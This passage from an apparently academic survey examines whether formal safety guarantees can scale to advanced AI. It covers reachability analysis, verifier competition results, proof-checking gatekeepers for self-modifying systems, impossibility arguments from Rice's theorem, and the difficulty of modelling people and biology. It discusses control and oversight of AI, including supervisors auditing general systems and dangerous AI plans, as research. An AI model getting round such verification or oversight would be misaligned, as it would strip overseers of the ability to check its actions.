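The proofs in the previous section each tracked a single variable, such as a temperature or a water level. Whether similar guarantees are possible for larger models depends on the method of proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an important method, works only for small models and would fail long before the scale of an advanced AI system and its surroundings. Methods that exploit the form of the equations can provide guarantees for larger models.

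### Reachability and the curse of dimensionality

An engineer had to choose a controller and guess a safe set before proving the tank safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes both from the equations. It finds every state from which some controller can keep the plant out of danger, whatever the disturbance does within its limits.

Let l(x) be the margin of safety in state x, which is negative exactly when x is unsafe. For the tank, l(x) = 1 − |x|. Let V_k(x) be the smallest margin over the next k steps when the controller takes the best actions and the disturbance takes its worst values. Then

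V₀(x) = l(x),  V_{k+1}(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V_k(f(x, u, w)) }.

A controller can keep the plant safe for k steps if and only if the plant starts in a state where V_k(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the differential equation that the method is named after.

The unstable tank follows x′ = 1.5x + u + w, with the valve limited to 0.3 and the disturbance to 0.1. A level x above the target is safe for one step if 1.5x − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ 1, so x can be at most 0.8. For two steps, the next level must itself be at most 0.8, which lowers the bound to 0.667, and for three steps the bound is 0.578. With more steps, the bound keeps falling towards 0.4. Above 0.4, the valve cannot stop the level from rising under the worst disturbance.

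Such a calculation can rarely be done by hand, so a computer usually stores V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per dimension and eight bytes per point, the grid takes up 8 megabytes in three dimensions (10⁶ points), 8 terabytes in six (10¹² points) and 800 exabytes in ten (10²⁰ points). Control theorists call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) both put the practical limit of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at about five dimensions. Many ordinary machines exceed this limit. A drone, for example, has twelve dimensions, which describe its position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) therefore calls direct use of the method intractable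 in most cases.

### Large problems with favourable structure

A grid treats every combination of values as a separate case, whatever form the equations take. A proof that uses their form can be far cheaper. Imagine a thousand of the original, stable tanks in a row, each with its own valve and controller, and suppose that each tank also picks up 4 per cent of the deviation of each neighbour:

xᵢ′ = 0.8xᵢ + 0.04xᵢ₋₁ + 0.04xᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ,  |wᵢ| ≤ 0.1.

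If every level is in the safe range now, then at the next step

|xᵢ′| ≤ 0.8 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.98,

so every level is still in the safe range. This single line covers a thousand tanks or a million. A grid for a thousand tanks would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ points. Control guarantees therefore do not depend on low dimension as such.

They do depend on structure. If each tank picked up 4 per cent of the deviation of all 999 others, the bound would be about 41, and the deviations really could keep growing together. Both cases have the same number of variables, but in the first only two neighbours affect each tank.

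Optimization has a similar divide. A dispatcher with a million power stations and a single total demand can sort the stations by price and use the cheapest first. Any linear program can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Linear programs are convex, and in any convex problem a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall, so the solver can stop there. Checking a linear program's dual prices takes one pass through its coefficients. Industrial controllers were already solving large problems of this kind decades ago. The olefins plant controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey had 603 outputs, and a grid over those outputs alone would need 10¹²⁰⁶ points. Its size shows that computing actions can scale, although a safety proof rarely came with those actions.

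If each power station must be either on or off, with a cost for starting it, the search becomes harder. Fifty stations allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers can often rule out most of them without checking each one, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem. Chess is a more extreme case. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays it well, and they hope that world models will likewise be easier to understand than the AI systems those models help to check. The rules give an exact model of the game, yet nobody has proved, for any chess program, that it never loses. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and nobody has found a pattern that would allow a short proof covering all of them.

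Engineers can manage a large problem when it has a favourable structure and they know what that structure is. Better tools for finding proofs, including AI systems, could discover useful structure that people have missed, but they could not create it in a problem that lacks it.

### Splitting a proof into parts

One way to use structure is to break a large system into smaller ones. Chen and Tomlin treat *decoupled* systems, whose parts evolve separately, and reconstruct the solution for the whole from the solutions for the parts. The reconstruction is exact, whereas most approximate methods give up some accuracy to save computation. A six-dimensional system that splits into two three-dimensional parts then needs two grids of 10⁶ points instead of one grid of 10¹².

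Parts that affect each other need a *contract*, which states what each part guarantees and what it assumes about the others. In the row of tanks, each tank guarantees to stay within the safe range if its neighbours do. Each tank's guarantee for the next step relies only on its neighbours' levels at the present step, so the proof works by induction and is not circular. With a weaker contract, in which the neighbours guaranteed only to stay within 2 units of their targets, the bound would be 0.8 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 1.06 and the proof would fail.

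Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI systems, but they note that some AI components have no formal specification. Nobody can state in full what it means for a driverless car's vision network to recognise a pedestrian. It is easier to state what the whole car must do, such as avoid collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques that start from such a requirement and infer how to divide the system into components and what contracts should hold between them. Someone still has to examine the real vision network to find out whether it satisfies its inferred contract.

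### Certificates that a neural network learns

When a system does not split neatly, engineers can train a neural network to replace the grid. DeepReach, the method that *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* builds on, uses a network to approximate the function V. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) instead uses the fact that in many machines the actuator commands enter the equations linearly. The best command is then usually at one of the actuator's limits, so a yes-or-no classifier can choose it. The number of classifiers for each time step does not depend on the number of dimensions. The paper tests the method in two simulated scenarios and on a small four-rotor drone.

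Both methods are approximate, and a network that is accurate at a million sampled states may be wrong at another. A *neural certificate* addresses this by separating training from checking. The engineer uses sampled states to train a network to serve as a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. A verifier then searches the entire state space for a violation. If it finds one, the engineer adds that state to the training data and retrains the network. Once the verifier proves that no violation exists, it doesn't matter how the network learned, just as it doesn't matter how a solver found its dual prices.

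This moves much of the difficulty into the check. The inequality for the tank took one line because |x| has a simple form, whereas a neural network may have thousands of units, each of which passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. Consider a network with only two such units,

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

and the claim that y ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 2. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so simple bounds show only that y is at least −1. A verifier can do better by splitting the range at x = 1. Below that point, the second unit is off and y equals x. Above it, the first unit outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0. The leading verifiers combine more refined bounds with this kind of splitting. Since each unit can be on or off, n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

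### Results from the verification competition

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the seventh round, in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the sixth, in which seven ranked tools attempted 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in each set could total at most six hours. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

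| Network's task | Property | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Correct advice throughout a region of flight states | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | Safe set is invariant and satisfies the constraints | 1,000–4,000 | Within the six-hour total | 12 of 12 |
| Classifying sentences | Same class throughout a box of inputs | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
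| Classifying images with small transformers | Same class after tiny changes to pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Classifying images in 100 categories | Same class after small changes to pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | Within the six-hour total | 18 of 18 |

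The aircraft networks have 300 units each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve each problem in about two minutes or less, so the worst-case count predicted the actual running time poorly. The number of parameters also predicts difficulty imperfectly. The tool solved every problem on the largest network, VGGNet-16, but failed to solve over a third of those on the much smaller transformers. However, the transformer set's organizers had removed most of the easy problems, while some VGGNet-16 problems changed only a single pixel.

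The safety certificate problems most closely resemble the control proofs in the previous section. They have two to six state dimensions, and the verifier must cover the whole state space instead of a small region around one example. α,β-CROWN proved six certificates correct and refuted six. In a related set with six inputs, it solved all 80 problems about whether a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. This set uses a small trained network for the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a learned approximation of the quadrotor.

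The sentence classifiers come closer to the concerns of AI safety. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. The organisers generate rewordings, turn each sentence into numbers with a separate language model, and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 433 of these boxes and found a counterexample in the other 647. Even a successful proof about the small classifier does not cover the language model in front of it, or a rewording that falls outside the box.

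The verifiers also make mistakes. One set contained 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, reported 12 of these false properties as proven, and CORA reported 18. Some apparent counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another because of rounding. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require tools to produce a proof when they report that no counterexample exists.

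### From verified networks to frontier models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as the competition's transformers. Those transformers had only two or three layers, because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they classified about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. There is a large gap between such networks and today's most capable models. The requirement that a picture keep its label after a tiny change is also far easier to state than the requirement that a piece of advice harm nobody. The Singapore Consensus ends its engineering sequence with verification, but the competition offers no evidence that current tools can verify a whole frontier model against a broad specification.

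However, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a developer of guaranteed-safe AI to verify each output instead of the model itself, which works even if the model is a black box. If a trillion-parameter model proposes to run the three power stations at 500, 300 and 100 megawatts, checking the plan against the stated limits takes three comparisons and one addition. The size of the proof then depends on the plan, the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest shortening the period for which each output stays in force, so that the verifier has less of the future to cover.

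For a dispatch plan, this is a strong answer to the problem of scale. It helps less with a business strategy, because the verifier would have to trace the strategy's effects through a model of customers and competitors. The difficulty has moved from the inside of the network to its surroundings, whose structure may be no easier to verify.

### Which levels of verification count as guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, according to the strength of the assurance they give.

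| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative assurance |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Tests that randomly fill in a template to cover more cases |
| 4 | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input given unlimited time |
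| 7 | The same eventual coverage, with a search aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | A known bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They write that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10, but their formal definition also admits Levels 6 and 7, where guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Such guarantees are of little use to someone who has to decide by a set date whether to switch a system on. For formal proofs, they consider Level 9 sufficient, because a program that checks proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect instead of the proof.

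The tank proof is at Level 10, and a correct proof from α,β-CROWN is at Level 9. ChatGPT's months of evaluation before release would fall mostly at the lower levels. But the scale measures only how well a verifier supports a claim, so a Level 9 proof about one pixel may matter less than a Level 4 search for dangerous behaviour.

According to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", guarantees at the upper levels required highly specialised labour in 2024, even for fairly simple properties of software. Its authors expect AI systems to take over much of this work. They propose training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, and allowing it to do nothing except add facts to a formal library. They also argue that much of the work needs doing only once, because developers could reuse a specification and a verification method for each new system. Proofs would then take less labour to find, provided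 that proofs of a manageable length exist.

### Rice's theorem and the case for impossibility

Some critics argue that the obstacle to proof is one of principle. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem (1953), which holds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever does something unsafe. If a checker could do this, we could use it to find out whether an arbitrary program H ever finishes. We would write a new program that simulates H harmlessly and then, if H finishes, does something unsafe. The checker would classify the new program as unsafe exactly when H finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

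*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) builds on this theorem to argue that no algorithm can persistently certify a genuinely general system as safe. The single-author preprint also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Some safe AI systems may therefore have no safety proof within a given formal system.

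A universal guarantee across all possible hardware is out of reach, even though real computers are finite. A verifier with enough time could examine every state of a finite computer, and Melo and colleagues argued along these lines in 2025 that AI systems restricted to finite computations that always halt escape the problem. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The proof translates a program into a statement that some finite structure satisfies exactly if the program halts.

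Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the computation may be intractable. Finiteness alone helps little in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, more than the grid for a thousand tanks.

Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that no algorithm can predict, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Adding a second AI system as a supervisor does not help, in Gumbau Mezquita's view, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system would itself be general and would need a supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a certificate can remain valid only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and equates these with narrow AI.

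### Planning under partial observation

Complexity theory gives another argument, which applies even to very small models. Suppose the tank's gauge shows only "high" or "low". The best action may depend on the whole sequence of past readings, and after 20 steps there are more than a million possible sequences. The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which a planner sees only imperfect signals of the true state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) restates the known result that learning and planning in these models are both intractable in general, even with few states, actions and observations. Some versions become undecidable when the plan can be of any length. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), this is true in the worst case even for planning with no observations.

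An AI system in the open world sees only a small part of its surroundings, so these results are relevant. But they concern methods that must handle every problem of a given type, often by finding the best plan, whereas a safety engineer can look for one acceptable plan for one plant. For example, if the gauge on the original tank can be wrong by up to 0.1, the controller corrects a fifth of the reading instead of a fifth of the true deviation, and the bound becomes 0.8 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.92. The range is still invariant, and the valve, which can deliver 0.3, never has to deliver more than 0.22. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues similarly that, for learning agents, worst-case results cannot settle whether an approach is viable, because much depends on how the task is represented and what feedback the environment gives.

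### Accepting only systems that come with a proof

The same approach answers much of the argument from Rice's theorem. A gatekeeper can accept only programs that come with a valid safety proof and reject all others, including safe ones. It could accept the tank controller, for example, because one line of arithmetic proves it safe. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but not one whose only errors are rejecting safe programs.

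The reply extends to systems that modify themselves, if the gatekeeper requires a proof before each change takes effect. Suppose that a program may change the fraction k of the tank's deviation that its controller corrects. The safe range remains invariant whenever k is between 0.1 and 0.3, since the valve can deliver the correction and

|x′| ≤ (1 − k) + 0.1 ≤ 1.

The program can retune itself within these limits at every step, forever, and the tank will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita therefore ties a lasting certificate too strictly to fixed behaviour. But a controller that can adjust only one number is still narrow, and the example doesn't show how general a system can remain under such a rule.

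Gumbau Mezquita anticipates some of this. The preprint discusses proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the recipient checks, and classes it among the containment methods that must give up the freedom to self-modify, a limit on verification time, or an exact guarantee. This claim is easier to defend than one of impossibility, and supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can accept most of it because they already plan to reject systems without proofs and their definition allows bounds on probabilities.

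The difficulty of a proof depends on the specification. A developer might prove that a very general system never uses more than a set amount of memory, but this would be little evidence that the system is safe. A proof that it meets a specification ruling out serious harm would be much more useful, but far fewer general systems could be proven to meet one. Designers can make a proof more likely by building systems that are easier to verify, as the organizers of the transformer problems did, but those systems may be less capable.

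Verifying outputs preserves more generality, because the model that proposes plans can be as large and opaque as its developers like, but it restricts what the model may do. When a plan for a power grid is rejected, the operator falls back on a more conservative schedule, which costs more. A general assistant under the same rule could act only where someone had supplied a world model and a specification that made a proof possible. Everywhere else, it would have to do nothing or hand the task to a person.

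## Closed plants and open-ended world models

A gatekeeper can check the effects of a plan only against a world model, so it can be relied on only where people can build models they have good reason to trust. Engineers have built such models of ovens, turbines and refineries for decades, because an industrial plant has a boundary that somebody built, a short list of relevant variables, parameters that experiments can measure, and dynamics that stay much the same from month to month. Some or all of these features are missing when an AI system's environment includes people, markets, software and other AI systems.

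### How engineers come to trust a plant model

An oven's walls limit what can affect its temperature. Heat enters from the element and leaves through the walls or the open door, and an engineer can identify these routes from the drawings. The boundary therefore determines which variables belong in the equation. They include the temperatures inside and outside the oven and the power of the element. The engineer can omit variables that have no way to affect the oven's temperature, such as the price of flour.

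The engineer still needs the numbers. *System identification* is the practice of estimating a model's parameters from experiments on the plant. Suppose the oven follows

T′ = T − a(T − 20) + bu,

where the heat loss a and the heating rate b are unknown. A cold oven at 20°C loses no heat, so the rise in its first ten seconds at full power is b. To find a, the engineer heats the oven to 220°C, switches the element off and waits. If the reading falls to 218°C in ten seconds, a is 2/200, or 0.01.

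This estimate is poor if each reading can be wrong by half a degree. The true fall could be from 1 to 3 degrees, so a could be from 0.005 to 0.015. If the engineer waits ten minutes instead, the reading falls to 129.4°C, and the engineer can narrow a to between 0.0099 and 0.0101 with the same thermometer. A robust proof can cover every value in that range. The engineer can also test the equation on a second run not used for the estimate, where a bad prediction would suggest a missing variable.

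These experiments work partly because the engineer decides when to switch the element on. Someone who only watched a cook use the oven might notice that it heats up at six o'clock and conclude that the time of day causes the heating. The results also stay useful because the oven changes slowly. Its door seal wears, but a yearly test is enough to catch that. Modelling the oven also doesn't change how it behaves.

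### People, markets, software and other AI systems

The table compares the oven with four kinds of surroundings that a general-purpose AI system would meet.

| Surroundings | Boundary | Variables | Parameters | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | Walls that somebody built | A handful | Measured by experiment | Change slowly with wear |
| People | They can act anywhere and pass on what they hear | Include beliefs and intentions that nobody can observe directly | Ethics and cost limit the experiments | People learn and change their minds |
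| Markets | New firms and products can enter | Include traders' private plans | One history, which nobody can rerun | Traders react to forecasts |
| Software | Built, but connected to other people's programs | Written in the code, which may be secret | Testable on an exact copy | Change with each update |
| Other AI systems | As wide as their access to tools and networks | Billions of weights, which the owner may not disclose | Testable, but on a tiny share of possible inputs | Change with retraining, and may respond strategically |

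Software comes closest to the oven. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) observe in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that programmers define the correctness of traditional software relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas AI systems work in environments that their designers only partly know. Even traditional software no longer has a fully known model once it uses the internet. A sequence of ordinary requests may trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, and a verifier that lacks the server's code cannot rule this out.

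Grid operators can forecast the evening peak in demand without understanding any single household, because millions of habits average out. But people also respond to the system that relies on the forecast. If an AI system warns of a medicine shortage, buyers may stock up and bring the shortage forward. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a million safe miles by a driverless car suggest a failure rate below about one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so engineers should assume that conditions will shift.

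### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from, for example, the scientific literature |
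| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, perhaps written with the help of machine learning |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits specifications that concern only a system's outputs, though it looks odd at the top of the scale. A verifier can check "Never command more than 600 megawatts from station C" without a model of the grid, by checking the command itself. At Level 5, no system can meet a specification that nobody gets hurt, because any action hurts somebody in some possible world.

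According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a model that engineers write by hand would be at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high for most control engineering models. The oven equation came from an experiment with a thermometer, and nobody has proved that it follows from physics, so by the definitions in the table it belongs at Level 3. The older fields built their record mostly with models that experts had checked against measurements.

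For environments too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Another option is Bayesian learning, which keeps a distribution over theories consistent with the data and so avoids confident errors in new situations. The exact calculation is usually intractable, but approximations improve with more computation. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of society. The guarantee then depends on the weaker models wherever the specification concerns people.

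The term "world model" can mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) points out that in textbooks, the world model is the internal simulator that an agent uses to plan. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a model that the verifier can use and people can trust, but an agent may plan very well with a model that meets neither requirement.

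### The per-step error bound

One objection to the programme is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and they illustrate this with a short calculation. Suppose that a verifier proves that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

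(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step lasts ten seconds, 10,000 steps take about 28 hours and a year takes about 3.15 million steps.

| Error per step (ε) | Guarantee over 10,000 steps | Guarantee over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 36.8% | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.0% | 4.3% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% | 96.9% |

Even a model that errs only once in a million steps supports almost no guarantee over a year. The bound is conservative in one respect, because many model errors would do no harm, but in other respects its requirements on ε are demanding.

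The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Suppose a model is certain to fail exactly once in 10,000 steps, at a step chosen at random. Before the run begins, its chance of failing at any particular step is 10⁻⁴, so the formula would give a 36.8 per cent chance of completing the run without an error, although the true chance is zero. If engineers know only the chance of error at each step taken separately, they can guarantee only that the chance of an error-free run is at least 1 − nε. For 10,000 steps, this bound is 99 per cent when ε is 10⁻⁶, but zero when ε is 10⁻⁴.

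The limit must also hold in the states the policy reaches. A model may be accurate on average over past data but inaccurate in the unusual states a capable optimizer finds.

Finally, someone has to know ε. If a model makes no errors in N independent test steps, ε is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting an ε of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes three million error-free steps, or nearly a year at ten seconds per step. An oven maker could finish in four days by running a hundred ovens at once. An economy cannot be tested in parallel this way, and it would change before the test was over.

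Simulation does not solve this problem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that run a learned controller many times and use the results to bound how often it breaks its limits. Such a bound applies to a distribution of runs and may miss the worst case. Runs inside the world model also give no information about how far the model differs from the world.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

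Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and they note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose to model people by *nondeterminism* instead, with the world model giving each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must allow for every behaviour in the set, as it does for the disturbances to a tank, but it is difficult to choose which behaviours the set should include.

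Suppose a town's power line has 3 megawatts to spare at night. A thousand households own electric cars, each of which draws 7 kilowatts while charging. An AI system can text households to offer cheap 2 a.m. charging, and we assume households charge at that hour only if they have heard of the offer. The specification requires that the cars never draw more than 3 megawatts in total.

Suppose at most 30 per cent of recipients took up such offers in past trials, and the modeller assumes that this will continue and that nobody passes an offer on. The verifier approves the system's plan to text all 1,000 households because, under these assumptions, at most 300 cars will charge, drawing 2.1 megawatts. A popular charging app then starts accepting cheap offers automatically, 60 per cent of households respond, and their cars draw 4.2 megawatts. The guarantee is false even though the proof is correct,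 because the set of behaviours was too narrow.

A more careful modeller assumes that recipients may tell anyone about the offer, and that any household that hears of it may respond. Under this model, a single text could lead to 1,000 cars charging at once, drawing 7 megawatts from the line. The verifier can therefore approve only a plan that sends no texts.

A middle course is to assume that every recipient may respond but that nobody passes the offer on. The system can then text 428 households, whose cars together draw just under 3 megawatts. This guarantee still holds if households use the app, but not if they forward the offer to their neighbours. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on facts about the town that no verifier can supply.

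The grid operator can also avoid the problem by installing a switch that caps total charging at 3 megawatts. The operator can then use the widest set of behaviours, because nothing the households do can overload the line. This means relying on an assumption about a device, which engineers know how to test, instead of an assumption about people. A similar safeguard is much harder to find when the possible harm is that someone believes a falsehood or invests their savings badly.

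Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends the use of wide sets in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model needs to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps things that cannot. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and that prediction may be all the specification requires. Ammann also points out that a simple abstraction can be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber. She describes the result as good enough to beat most humans, but acknowledges that the abstraction has no certified error bound. The robot is therefore good evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that anyone can show them to be sound.

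Soundness is especially hard to achieve when modeling people, because the set of possible reactions must include rare ones. If one person in a million would respond to a piece of advice by doing something dangerous, a service with a million users would have one such user on average. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Reactions can be bounded this way for car charging, since a household can only charge or not charge, but the known sound sets for open-ended advice are so wide that they rule out almost all advice.

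### The dispute over biology and initial conditions

Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, value formal methods for software but argue that advocates of formal verification promise too much about the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to be limited in the same way, holding only for simplified and uncertain representations of the world.

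Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that a developer of guaranteed-safe AI who has a world model, a specification and a verifier still has to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says. He would prefer developers to spend the time working out directly which threats matter and why.

Biology is the critics' main example. Omohundro and Tegmark, co-authors of the 2024 paper, had earlier proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what all human DNA does and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. He says the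 state of the art in 2022 was a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell.

Dickson adds that even a perfect simulator would need *initial conditions*, a description of the state the simulation starts from. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

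Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions. The theory has passed every test at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve fewer than ten. Engineering disciplines have their own formal models and design rules on top of it. He also argued that designers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can build systems with verification in mind, and that a proof does not require a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, the spring has stiffness k and there is no friction, the total energy

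E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where x is the displacement and v the speed. The displacement therefore never exceeds √(2E/k), however long the weight swings, and nobody has to calculate its path.

The example counters Dickson's claim that proofs would need vast simulations, at least for systems with such a conserved or shrinking quantity. The appeal to physics is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Someone has to learn those facts by observation, just as an engineer has to measure a spring before using physics to predict what it will do.

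Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete initial conditions. If a model works with sets, it may be enough to know that a variable starts within some range. A range is enough for the stable tank, whose next deviation is 0.8 times the present one plus the disturbance. If the engineer's knowledge of the level is off by 0.1 at the start, that error shrinks to about 0.01 after ten steps. But if each person infected with a virus infects two more, one unnoticed case leads to more than 1,000 new cases in the tenth generation, so a model that allows for one unnoticed case will soon have to allow for an epidemic.

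Growth of this kind does not always prevent a useful bound. Nobody can forecast the weather for a day next winter, but builders can design a roof for the heaviest snow the region might get. Researchers would need a similar quantity they can bound for biological harm, and they do not have one for organisms in general.

The critics' argument is much weaker against a narrower proposal in the 2024 paper, for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If regulators supply a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, and the proof does not need a model of the human body. The guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list. The paper also describes a far more ambitious system, which would verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. This would require a model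 of how molecular structure leads to disease, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that the science needed to build one is missing.

### Do dangerous plans imply accurate models?

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably. They argue that if a system can do this, it must be possible to build accurate world models, and that if nobody can build them, AI systems will be less dangerous.

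*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the argument some mathematical support. Suppose an agent always performs within a fixed margin of the best possible level on a sufficiently varied range of simple goals, some with several steps. The paper proves that the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that others can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to environments with random events.

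However, the theorem requires competence across many goals, and a system can be dangerous with much less. For example, a thief who wants to empty a warehouse needs to predict a guard's route on only one night, and can choose a night when few people are around. A verifier certifying a delivery plan for the same warehouse has to consider every way the plan might hurt someone. If each plan has 20 steps and people may react to each step in three ways, the thief can rely on one likely sequence of reactions, while the verifier has to cover about 3.5 billion. The verifier may find a pattern that covers most of these sequences at once, but the thief's success does not show that such a pattern exists.

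The thief also needs less accuracy, because an attack that works one time in ten is a serious threat, while a safety guarantee with that failure rate is worthless. The thief can also watch what happens and adjust. Such feedback can often replace prediction, as it does for the tank controller, which keeps the level in range without forecasting the disturbance. Some harmful acts need hardly any prediction. For example, someone can release a contagious virus without knowing who will catch it.

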